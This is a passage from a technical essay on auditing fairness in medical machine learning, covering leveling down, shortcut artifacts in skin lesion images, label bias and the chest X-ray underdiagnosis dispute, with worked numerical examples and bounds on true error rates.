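Flagging fewer people in A satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, but it leaves 150 more ill people undetected and helps nobody in B. It adds about 113 errors overall, because it also avoids some false alarms, while flagging more people in B adds 288. Software that equalizes true positive rates with as few errors as possible would therefore flag fewer people in A. Equalized odds is little better for A. The last row shows the only way to equalize both true and false positive rates while still flagging the highest-risk patients in each group first, short of flagging everyone or no one. There, A's detection rate falls by 26 points and B's rises by 4.

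In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell use "leveling down" to describe developers making one group's results worse only to match another's. They trace it to the usual practice of maximizing accuracy subject to parity. Changing the predictions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and changing them in both groups closes the gap faster than improving results for the worse-off group alone. When they ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard income and credit datasets, the toolkits raised the rate being equalized for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the advantaged one. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap but lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

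An audit of a debiased model needs each group's error rates before and after debiasing, because the gap between groups is not enough to detect leveling down. Even those rates don't show whether the losses were necessary. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization (2026)* compares models with the Pareto front, the set of models in which no group can do better unless another does worse. On three classification tasks, adding a penalty for unfairness during training produced models well away from that front, so at least one group could have done better without any other doing worse.

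Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace parity with a minimum rate for every group, so a developer would gain nothing by making the model worse for group A. In the example, requiring a true positive rate of at least 70% would still raise group B's false positive rate to about 44%. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept more false alarms for disadvantaged groups if the health system pays for the extra follow-up. They also allow that leveling down may occasionally be justified, for instance as a temporary tactic to keep a model off the market until it works acceptably for everyone.

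Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, applied minimum rates to three collections of medical images and consider them more clinically relevant than equal opportunity. A minimum is also subject to chance. To be reasonably sure that a rate will exceed k on n new ill patients, a developer who measures it on m ill patients needs a result of at least

k + z√[k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n)]

With a minimum of 70%, 100 ill patients in each sample and 95% confidence (z = 1.645), the model must find about 81% of ill patients during validation.

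### The case for parity

The 30-point gap is still harmful. An ill person in group B has a 50% chance of detection instead of 80%, and a missed illness does the same damage whether the cause is a faulty model or a different mix of risks.

The gap may also be avoidable. The model's estimates are correct given the information it has, but that information may be worse for B. Suppose a new test could divide B's 800 low-risk patients into 120 whose risk is really 80% and 680 whose risk is about 9%. Flagging those 120 would raise B's true positive rate to 80% with 24 more false alarms, and B's false positive rate would be about 9%. Reaching the same true positive rate without the test would add 384 false alarms. An auditor who dismissed the original gap because the model was calibrated would have no reason to look for such a test.

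A very bad model can still be calibrated. If a developer ignored everything known about the individuals in B and gave each of them a score of 32%, the group's average risk, the model would be perfectly calibrated for B. At a threshold of 0.5, it would find none of B's ill patients. An audit of error rates would detect this problem.

Pfohl and colleagues note that unequal social conditions contribute to differences in health between racial and ethnic groups. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that acting on accurate data about victims of injustice can compound that injustice, and that this is a moral reason against doing so, although other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a model that allocates scarce treatment by expected survival could give low priority to people whose chances are poor because they received bad care in the past.

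However, this argument does not always favor equal error rates. If group A is sicker because its members live in polluted neighborhoods, accurate scores direct more care to them, and leveling down would take some of that care away.

### What each side would count as evidence

The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers, holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires, because a score should mean the same thing whatever a person's group. On this view, a 30-point gap in true positive rates would not be evidence of bias, but it would be evidence of bias if 30% of A's patients with a score of 20% turned out to be ill and only 20% of B's did. The philosopher Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and only a perfectly accurate model can be calibrated for all of them.

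Defenders of error-rate measures start from the harm that mistakes cause. Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that someone has failed to do so. In the example, the ratio is 1 to 1 in group A (100 of each) and 1 to 4 in group B (40 and 160), even though the hospital weighed the two kinds of error identically. Hellman regards such a difference as only suggestive, since the ratio also depends on how common the illness is.

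Lazar and Stone set a more demanding standard, under which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The hypothetical new test for group B would be evidence that such an improvement was possible. Its results should also trouble someone who cares only about accurate scores, because the old model put 96 ill people at 20% risk when better information would have put them at 80%.

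A hospital thus has reason to investigate a model with a large gap and to check how the developers achieved a small one. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, built this kind of audit for clinical models. They look for systematic differences in error that lack a clinical justification, and they report missed cases and false alarms separately for each group. They do not declare a model fair just because debiasing has narrowed a gap. If a hospital finds a model that detects more of B's ill patients without harming A's, it has good evidence that the original gap was avoidable. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the gap was unavoidable, because a measurement nobody has taken yet might still close it.

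## Why a random test split keeps the bias of its source

The examples so far have taken for granted that the test split describes the people the model will serve. Because developers usually draw that split at random from the dataset they train on, both parts have the same distribution:

P_train(X, Y, A) = P_test(X, Y, A)

A random split draws the training and test sets from the same dataset, so both contain its flaws. If clinics photographed malignant moles with a ruler more often than harmless ones, a ruler predicts malignancy equally well in the training and test images, apart from chance differences.

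In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) measured this in about 20,600 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive of skin photographs. They tracked seven artifacts, which are features of the photograph that are not part of the disease. After a random split, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.14 in the training images and 0.16 in the test images. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.14 for dark corners, and −0.14 and −0.15 for colored patches stuck to the skin. According to *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on skin diagnosis, rulers correlate with melanoma because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them.

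Debiasing does not change the test images. A developer can reweight the training images, add an adversary or move the thresholds, but a ruler still predicts melanoma in the test split. A model that stops using rulers therefore loses an advantage on that split. *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (2023) makes the same point about datasets with mild bias, where the more robust model should be expected to score worse.

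### One shortcut from the clinic to the audit

Colored calibration patches are an example of this. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign images from the ISIC archive. The patches appeared in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and none of the malignant ones. A patch is therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without a clinical basis.

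A random split put 80% of the images in the training set and 20% in the test set. The test set therefore probably had about 1,800 benign images with patches, and it had no malignant images with patches. The rule "if there is a patch, the lesion is benign" was correct for every image with a patch in both sets.

Nauta and colleagues then trained VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, and checked whether it had learned the rule. They used software to paint artificial skin over the patches in benign test images, and they inserted patches into 361 malignant ones. The network based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and inserting a patch significantly increased the number of malignant lesions it classified as benign.

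Suppose developers debias such a model for sex by giving more weight to images of women until the true positive rates for women and men match on the test split. The reweighted data still contain no malignant lesion with a patch, so training still does not penalize the shortcut. The audit will miss it too, because a true positive rate counts only malignant cases. None of the 492 malignant test images has a patch, so the shortcut cannot lower the rate for women or men.

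The harm begins when a clinic uses patches differently from the archive. Suppose the model finds 85% of malignant lesions in both groups A and B when no patch is present, but only 42.5% when one is. If the clinic photographs a fifth of group B's malignant lesions with a patch and none of group A's, the detection rate in B falls to 76.5%, 8.5 points below the rate in A. A larger test split from the same archive would not have revealed the problem, because the archive has no malignant images with patches.

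As a remedy, Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches in the training images and retrained the network. This works on any type of model, but only for artifacts that somebody has noticed and can locate in the image. Judging the result also requires the edited test images, because the old model's shortcut raises its score on the original ones.

A model can also use skin color as a shortcut. *CAMEO* points out that if one diagnosis is photographed more often on lighter skin, a model can treat the healthy skin around a lesion as evidence. An audit by skin tone might catch this, but the ISIC archive had no skin-tone labels when *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) examined it. The researchers had to infer skin tone with an inaccurate algorithm, so an auditor who did the same would be comparing skin-tone groups with some images in the wrong group.

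### How much of the score comes from outside the lesion

*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) tested for shortcuts more generally by removing medical information from the images step by step. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiments but also replaced everything around the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUC of networks trained and tested on each kind of image, where 50% is chance.

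| What the network receives | Original background | Averaged background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Black box over the lesion | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Black box over the lesion and at least 70% of the image | 71.1% | 59.8% |

A network given images with a box covering the lesion still ranked a malignant case above a benign one 71% to 77% of the time. Not all of this is bias, since the surrounding skin may hold legitimate clues and the size of the box partly indicates the size of the lesion. But the photographers followed no common rule about distance, so even apparent size depends partly on the distance each happened to choose.

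To find the source of the bias, Bissoto, Valle and Avila marked the seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images. No single artifact was strongly correlated with malignancy. They suggest that networks may combine many weak clues or, more probably, that the main clues are invisible to people, such as subtle differences between cameras. If they are right, a developer who removes every ruler and patch may still leave most of the bias in both the training and test images.

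Auditors can also search for shortcuts without naming them in advance. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare maps of the image regions that three models rely on: the audited model, a model that predicts the patient's group, and a reference model trained on data roughly balanced by group. If the audited model and the group predictor share regions that the reference model does not account for, the audited model is probably using group-related features. They tested the method on five datasets, including ISIC images and chest X-rays, and found several distinct patterns with different error rates within a single dataset. However, a ruler whose presence predicts malignancy equally well in every group would be just as useful to the reference model, so the method could count it as legitimate evidence.

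### Reversing the correlation

A more direct test uses a test set in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Bissoto, Valle and Avila call this a trap set. They divide the images so that an artifact correlated with malignant lesions in training is correlated with benign ones in testing, and they strengthen both correlations.

Ordinary networks did very well on their training and validation images but poorly on the trap test, which was designed to expose the seven artifacts. ResNet18, a small standard network, had an AUC of 44.7% on the trap test, worse than guessing. An adversarial debiasing method that penalized the network for encoding the artifacts raised this only to 51.4%, about the same as guessing, although it also raised the AUC on ordinary clinical photographs from another collection from 65.8% to 68.2%.

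Bissoto and colleagues had more success in 2022, when they sorted the training images into more than 90 sets, one for each combination of artifacts and diagnosis that occurred, and trained the model to do well on the set where it performed worst. At the strongest setting, where rulers had a correlation with melanoma of 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing, this method raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.68. Replacing the background of the test images with random noise and enlarging the lesion raised it to 0.74. The same changes to the test images raised the ordinary model's AUC above 0.72, which suggests that it had learned useful features of the lesion but that the artifacts overrode them.

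When the bias was weak, the ranking reversed and the new training method scored below the ordinary one. A developer relying on a random test split would therefore have rejected the model that was better at ignoring artifacts.

A high score on a trap set shows resistance only to the artifacts that the researchers reversed. On four outside datasets, the gains were uneven and appeared mainly where the photographs shared some artifacts with the training images. How the sets are built also needs checking. *SwordBench* (2026) examined five published ISIC trap sets that were supposed to have different levels of bias, and found that the levels were statistically similar and that the sets shared many images.

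### Three sources of bias in a dataset

Rulers and patches are examples of a more general problem, and *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives a causal account of it. A patient has an underlying condition Z, which nobody observes directly, and a recorded label Y that may differ from it. The image contains features caused by the condition, X_Z, and features that reveal the patient's group, X_A. X_A might be skin color if the groups are racial, or the marks left by a particular scanner if the groups are hospitals. S is the selection of patients into the dataset.

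A dataset meets their "no-bias" criterion if the group-related features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A, S) = P(Y | X_Z, S)

If the criterion fails, even a perfectly trained model will use the group-related features, because they improve its predictions on this dataset. Jones and colleagues describe three main ways the criterion can fail. Each has a version that a model should learn from and one that it should not.

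| Disparity | What differs between groups | A difference the model should use | A difference it should not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the condition is, P(Z given A) | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to dermatology clinics, which changes how common skin cancer is in the data |
| Presentation | How the condition looks, P(X_Z given Z and A) | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | One region refers patients for ultrasound later, when the disease is more advanced |
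| Annotation | How people or software assign the label, P(Y given Z and A) | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis from a CT scan | Software extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language |

Jones and colleagues suggest correcting an unfair difference in prevalence by resampling or collecting more data, and an unfair difference in annotation by relabeling under one consistent policy. They know of no general fix for an unfair difference in presentation except better data. The wrong remedy can do harm. For example, forcing a model for Alzheimer's disease to ignore age makes its predictions worse for no benefit.

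### Why the data cannot tell fair from unfair

Suppose a dataset contains 200 malignant and 800 benign lesions from group A, and 100 malignant and 800 benign lesions from group B. The cancer may be rarer in B, or it may be equally common but half of B's patients with cancer could not get an appointment at the clinic. Either situation could produce the same images, labels and group sizes.

Suppose a lesion's appearance is four times as common among malignant lesions as among benign ones. In group A, the odds that the lesion is malignant are 200/800 × 4 = 1, or a risk of 50%. In group B, the odds are 100/800 × 4 = 0.5, or a risk of 33%. A model that can infer the group from skin color will learn both figures.

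If the cancer is rarer in B, 33% is correct. If patients were missing from the data and the model later screens everyone in B, the correct figure is 50%, and a hospital with a threshold of 40% will miss the cancers in B that look like this. In both cases, the test split has the same proportions as the training data, so the model appears perfectly calibrated for B. More data from the same clinic would only make the 33% estimate more precise.

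Jones and colleagues conclude that any method for measuring or reducing bias depends on causal and ethical assumptions that the dataset cannot supply. They suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model might be used and asking whether the groups would still differ there. To answer, an auditor needs to know who could get an appointment, when doctors referred patients and who assigned the labels. A known biological mechanism is a reason to keep a difference. They recommend asking a medical ethicist about disputed cases.

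The answer also affects which measure the audit should use. Jones and colleagues favor equal opportunity when every difference in the data is legitimate, and measures such as demographic parity when some differences are unfair. In the example, demographic parity would suit the history in which the cancer is equally common in both groups, but not the one in which it is rarer in B.

### A theorem about removing group information

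Many debiasing methods try to hide the patient's group from the model. In fair representation learning, developers train a network to convert the image into an internal summary R that is statistically independent of the group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a method cannot do everything its users want when the training and test data have the same distribution.

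The proof uses mutual information, I(U; V), which measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V and is zero when the two are independent. The method is effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have kept:

I_train(A; R_ordinary) > I_train(A; R_fair) = 0

It is harmless if the summary retains everything in the image that helps predict the test labels:

I_test(Y; R_fair) = I_test(Y; X_Z, X_A)

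The theorem states that a method can be both effective and harmless only if P_train ≠ P_test. The argument has three steps:

1. A well-trained ordinary model keeps only features that help it predict. If it kept group information, that information must have improved its predictions beyond what the disease features offered, so the training data fail the no-bias criterion.
2. A summary that is independent of the group can use only the disease features X_Z. The information in the full image equals I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z), and the fair summary can hold at most the first part. It is harmless only if the second part is zero, which means that the test data meet the no-bias criterion.
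3. If both datasets have the same distribution, they cannot differ on whether they meet the criterion.

On a random test split, then, either the ordinary model had no group information to remove, or removing it makes the recorded labels harder to predict. The method may still narrow a gap between groups, as leveling down does. Lower accuracy on the split does not prove that the model will be worse in practice, because the removed information may have been a shortcut.

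The result assumes that the ordinary model has enough training data to ignore useless features. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the group might help when there is too little data, because it simplifies the learning problem. The theorem gives no estimate of how much accuracy is lost. It covers only methods that remove group information, so it does not apply to adjusting thresholds.

They then tested the theory on five collections of medical images: two of chest X-rays, two of skin conditions and one of the back of the eye. Pairing each collection with the available attributes, such as sex, age or race, gave 11 combinations. They used four variants of each combination. One was the original data. In each of the other three, they changed the data for half of the ill patients in one group, by deleting it (prevalence), blurring the images (presentation) or labeling the patients healthy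 (annotation). They trained an ordinary model and two versions of fair representation learning five times on each variant, for a total of 660 runs.

With a random split of the original data, fair representation learning left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups in all 11 combinations. Another comparison used altered training data and unaltered test data. Here the method helped the disadvantaged group when the bias came from blurred images and the network could easily tell the groups apart. It gave little benefit when patients were missing or mislabeled. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy for both, perhaps because the features that reveal the group were entangled with those that reveal the disease.

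These results are evidence about artificial bias. Jones and colleagues treated the original datasets as unbiased to have a baseline for comparison, although real datasets usually have some bias already. They also point out that a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, but anyone who had the unbiased data could simply train on it.

A summary that passes an audit on one task may also fail on another. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) tested supposedly fair summaries of census and health records on prediction tasks not used to train them. Some led to larger demographic parity gaps than ordinary classifiers with no debiasing. A hospital that reuses an audited summary to predict a different illness therefore needs another audit.

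### What balancing the test data changes

Some researchers instead alter the test data by sampling equal numbers of people from each combination of group and label. This gives more precise error rates for small groups, and it can separate a model's own errors from differences in patient mix. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (Stanley, Souza et al., 2024) cites a chest X-ray study that resampled its test set for the second purpose. But the balanced set no longer represents the people in the dataset, let alone those in the clinic.

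If 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, a model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups flags 31% of A and 17% of B, a demographic parity gap of 14 points. In a test set where half of each group is ill, the same model flags 45% of both groups, and the gap disappears.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, found that balanced test sets had made results in a line of research look better than they were. Several studies, typically using such test sets, had reported that language models make fair predictions from tables of personal data if the prompt includes well-chosen examples. Li and colleagues applied eight methods of choosing examples to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. They compared balanced test sets of 512 people with random ones of the same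 size, repeating each test three times.

| Fairness gap | Average increase from balanced to random test set |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 138.4% |
| True positive rate | 49.7% |
| Average of the true and false positive rate gaps | 36.2% |

Demographic parity increases as the arithmetic predicts. The other two increases are more puzzling, because error rates are calculated separately for each combination of group and label, and sampling more or fewer people from one combination does not change its expected rate. Chance probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a random set of 512 people contains 20 high-earning women and 100 high-earning men, while the balanced set contains 128 of each. If the true positive rate is 70% for both sexes, the measured gap will average about 9 points in the random set and 5 in the balanced one, from sampling error alone. The study therefore gives good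 reason to distrust fairness results from balanced sets, but its percentages do not reliably show how much worse a medical model would do in use.

Balancing the test set by group and label does not remove shortcuts either. Within each group, malignant images still show rulers more often than benign ones, and *CAMEO* notes that shortcuts remain hidden in balanced tests drawn from the same source as the training data. An auditor could balance the rulers too, but not the patches, because the archive Nauta and colleagues used had no malignant images with patches.

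### Synthetic scans with a known bias

With real images, nobody can be sure which biases are present, so nobody knows what an audit should find. Stanley and colleagues avoided this problem by creating brain scans with a bias they designed themselves. They slightly deformed an average brain to produce 2,002 different "subjects", then added a small deformation in one region of 1,000 of them to represent disease.

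The bias was a second deformation elsewhere in the brain, which they gave to 70% of the diseased subjects and 30% of the healthy ones. In one version of the dataset it was next to the disease region, and in another it was in the opposite hemisphere. A third version had the same subjects without the second deformation. By training identical networks on all three, they could attribute any extra gap to the inserted bias.

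The shortcut raised the network's overall accuracy from 84.8% without the bias to 87.7% with the nearby version and 86.8% with the distant one. Comparing subjects with and without the second deformation exposed the problem, and the researchers then tried several ways to remove it. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, after subtracting those in the bias-free version.

| Training method | True positive rate gap, nearby bias | False positive rate gap, nearby bias | True positive rate gap, distant bias | False positive rate gap, distant bias |
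|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighting | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Reweighting weights each training scan to even out the combinations of group and disease, and it almost eliminated the gaps. Unlearning trains the network until it can no longer predict the group from its internal features. It reduced group prediction to chance, but more than half of the gap in true positive rates remained when the bias was close to the disease region. An auditor who checked only whether the network could still predict the group would have wrongly passed it.

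The bias-free version exposed two further problems. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3%, even though there was no inserted bias to remove. Training a separate model for each group created a gap of about 23 percentage points in true positive rates, because each model had learned from an unbalanced mix of diseased and healthy subjects. Stanley and colleagues point out that with real patients, the cause of such a gap might have remained unclear.

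The audit worked in this experiment because it compared groups defined by the shortcut. If the auditors had instead compared men and women, and the second deformation had been equally common in both, they would have found almost no gap even though the network still used the shortcut. Real auditors usually have this problem because they have records of sex and age but not of every oddity in how a scan was made.

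The test of reweighting was also easy, because the data had a single source of bias and a perfectly accurate record of which scans had it. Stanley and colleagues note that reweighting has failed on various real datasets, and they suggest adding more biases to the synthetic scans to find out why. They used one type of network and one kind of deformation, and they did not intend the deformation to represent any real population. The experiment can show that an audit or a remedy fails under known conditions, but not how often hospitals' data meet those conditions.

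## How biased labels can hide a disparity

An audit counts an error whenever the model disagrees with the recorded label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The records are correct for A, but in B they list 50 of the ill patients as healthy. Researchers call this label bias, which means that errors in recorded labels are more common, or of a different kind, in one group than in another.

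According to the records, B has 150 ill patients and 850 healthy ones. A model that reproduces the records exactly passes the audit because it has no recorded errors in either group, but it misses 50 of B's 200 ill patients (25%). A model that classifies every patient correctly has 50 recorded false positives in B, a rate of 5.9%, compared with 0% in A. It fails the audit if the auditor tolerates an equalized odds difference of at most 5 points.

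A developer might notice that the records show less illness in B and suspect that doctors missed some of it. The developer could then require demographic parity, which means flagging 50 more people in B. But if the developer starts with the model that reproduces the records and picks the 50 at random from the 850 people listed as healthy, only about 3 of the 50 will be ill.

| Model | False positive rate in A, by the records | False positive rate in B, by the records | Ill patients in B whom the model really misses |
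|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Finds every ill patient | 0% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Reproduces the records, plus 50 random people in B | 0% | 5.9% | About 23.5% |

All three models have a recorded true positive rate of 100% in both groups. The last two have identical recorded results, although one finds every ill patient and the other still misses almost a quarter of those in B. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) points out that undoing label bias means changing the labels of the right patients, which equalizing a statistic does not ensure.

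Label bias distorts risk scores too. Suppose the records hide a share h of B's ill patients, whatever their other characteristics, and never list a healthy person as ill. A formula from Favier and colleagues then reduces to

recorded risk = (1 − h) × true risk

Suppose doctors miss 25% of the true cases in group B. A patient in that group whose true risk is 60% then has a recorded risk of 45%. A model that fits the records well gives that patient a score of 45%, and a calibration check against the same records shows no error. At a threshold of 50%, the hospital does not flag the patient. An auditor who knew the miss rate could correct for this by lowering group B's threshold to 37.5%. But if doctors are more likely to miss mild or unusual cases, the miss rate varies from patient to patient, and no single threshold corrects the error.

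### The chest X-ray dispute

A dispute about chest X-rays shows how hard it is to rule out such errors in real data. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained image-recognition networks on three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had labeled the 707,626 images in these collections by searching radiologists' written reports for diseases.

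The researchers focused on the label "no finding", which the software assigned when it found none of the listed diseases. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease for whom the model predicts "no finding". They call it a false positive rate because "no finding" is the predicted class, but it is the false negative rate for disease. They split each collection at random, kept all of a patient's images in the same part, and used one threshold for all patients.

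In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection for which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had race and insurance data, underdiagnosis was higher among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes). It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis (healthy patients whom the model called ill). The researchers argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so the model was selectively mistaking ill patients from underserved groups for healthy ones. They warned that it might be amplifying underdiagnosis by doctors.

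The patterns by sex and age were similar in CheXpert and in the combined data, but in the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The researchers suggested that the small number of older patients might partly explain this. They also noted that the NIH hospital admits people because they have an illness it is studying, and acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records and might already contain the bias they were measuring.

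Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that a random split gives the test data the same label errors as the training data. A model that has learned to underdiagnose a group may therefore show no gap on the test data, while a fair model may show one. To treat a gap as evidence of underdiagnosis, an auditor has to assume that the test labels are largely correct. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the model could not have learned the bias from them.

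This argument shows that the audit is unreliable, but it does not explain the pattern in the X-rays. If doctors had missed disease in Black patients and a fair model had found it, the audit would have shown extra overdiagnosis among them, like the 5.9% in the opening example. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues instead found more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis.

Bernhardt and colleagues' other explanation fits better. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" applies to 7% of White women over 40 and 9% of Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, it applies to 15% of White women, 14% of Asian women and 21% of Black women. A model tends to give higher "no finding" scores to groups with more healthy people, so a shared threshold produces more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis in those groups. The 30-point gap in the calibrated model described earlier arose in much the same way.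 Developers can correct this effect, unlike label bias, by resampling, reweighting or adjusting thresholds. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) also argues that researchers must account for confounding factors before they attribute a difference to group membership. Age may be one such factor. Suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients under 40 and 10% of older ones, in both group A and group B. If 60% of B's ill patients are under 40 but only 20% of A's are, the model misses 22% of ill patients in B and 14% in A, although it treats people of the same age alike. Anatomy may also confound comparisons between the sexes. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) notes that breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray.

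Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They had already argued in their original paper that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when a disease is less common in one group, because the people the model misses are worse off whatever the reason. This is a good argument for caring about the gap, but it does not show that the model learned the gap from biased doctors.

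*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), which shares two authors with the original study, Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi, checked the labels. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labeled "no finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80.

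The check makes it less likely that the software's errors caused the gaps by race and sex. However, with 600 reports per sex, the 95% margin on a difference in accuracy is about 5 points, so the check could have missed modest differences. The radiologist also read only the reports, not the images, so the check could not have caught a disease that the doctor who wrote the report had overlooked.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* applies the same underdiagnosis measure to a newer kind of model and finds a gap of around 20 points in MIMIC between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. These age groups had the worst and best labels in the radiologist's check, so part of the gap may come from the labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that even random label errors increase a model's measured error,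 even if its actual performance is no worse.

The largest follow-up supports the threshold explanation. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models separately at the Boston and Stanford hospitals. No model's AUC differed significantly by race at either hospital, so the models ranked patients about equally well in every group. But at the shared threshold, 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other had false-alarm rates that differed significantly by race, meaning the share of X-rays without a given disease that the model wrongly flagged. The median differences were 12 and 6 points, respectively. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases.

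Lotfinia and colleagues also describe two earlier attempts to adjust for confounding. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease prevalence, which reduced some of the gaps. Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

The evidence now favors a narrower reading of the 2021 result. Models that use one threshold for everyone miss recorded disease more often in some groups, and much of the difference seems to come from patient mix and where the threshold falls. No one yet knows whether the models also repeat or amplify doctors' mistakes. Lotfinia and colleagues also used recorded labels, and measured against such labels, the model that reproduces the records in the opening example would have a perfect AUC in both groups.

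### Bounds on the true error rates

An auditor can calculate how far the true error rates could be from the recorded ones even when nobody knows which labels are wrong. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for criminal justice, where the record shows who was arrested again but not who committed another crime. The same calculation works for illnesses missing from medical records.

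It starts with the four counts of an ordinary audit, as shares of everyone in the group:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill | p₁₁ = 16% | p₁₀ = 4% |
| Recorded as well | p₀₁ = 8% | p₀₀ = 72% |

The recorded false negative rate is 4/(16 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose that a further share α of the group is ill but recorded as well. The model flags some of these hidden patients, a share α₁ of the group, and misses the rest, α₀. The first belong with the true positives and the second with the false negatives, so

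true false negative rate = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

Only α₀ is unknown once the auditor has chosen α. It is smallest, at zero, if the model flags every hidden patient, and largest, at α, if it misses them all. That gives the bounds

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

If α is 2%, the true rate is between 18% (4/22) and 27% (6/22). By the same reasoning, the true false positive rate, recorded as 10%, is between 7.7% and 10.3%.

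The next table shows how biased labels can hide a gap in false negative rates. Suppose group A's labels are correct and its false negative rate is also 20%, so the audit finds no gap.

| Hidden patients, as a share of group B | Hidden patients, as a share of B's ill | True false negative rate in B | True gap between B and A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 19.0% to 23.8% | −1.0 to 3.8 |
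| 2% | 9.1% | 18.2% to 27.3% | −1.8 to 7.3 |
| 5% | 20% | 16.0% to 36.0% | −4.0 to 16.0 |

If the auditor tolerates a gap of 5 points, the true gap could exceed that limit once hidden patients make up more than about 1 in 16 of B's ill patients. More test data does not narrow these ranges, because they come from uncertainty about the labels. Sampling error widens them further.

Within this range, values above 20% seem more likely than values below it. The true false negative rate is a weighted average of the recorded rate and the rate among hidden patients, so it exceeds 20% whenever the model misses more than 20% of the hidden patients. If it misses half of them and α is 2%, the true rate is 22.7%. Fogliato and colleagues consider it unlikely that a model would detect hidden cases better than recorded ones. The same is probably true in medicine, because an illness that a doctor overlooked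 may also be harder for a model to find, especially a model trained on that doctor's labels.

The radiologist's check of MIMIC-CXR suggests that α can be much larger than 2%. Suppose a third of a group's X-rays are labeled "no finding" and 36% of those labels are wrong. Hidden cases then make up 12% of the group, and if the recorded false negative rate is 20%, the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 32%.

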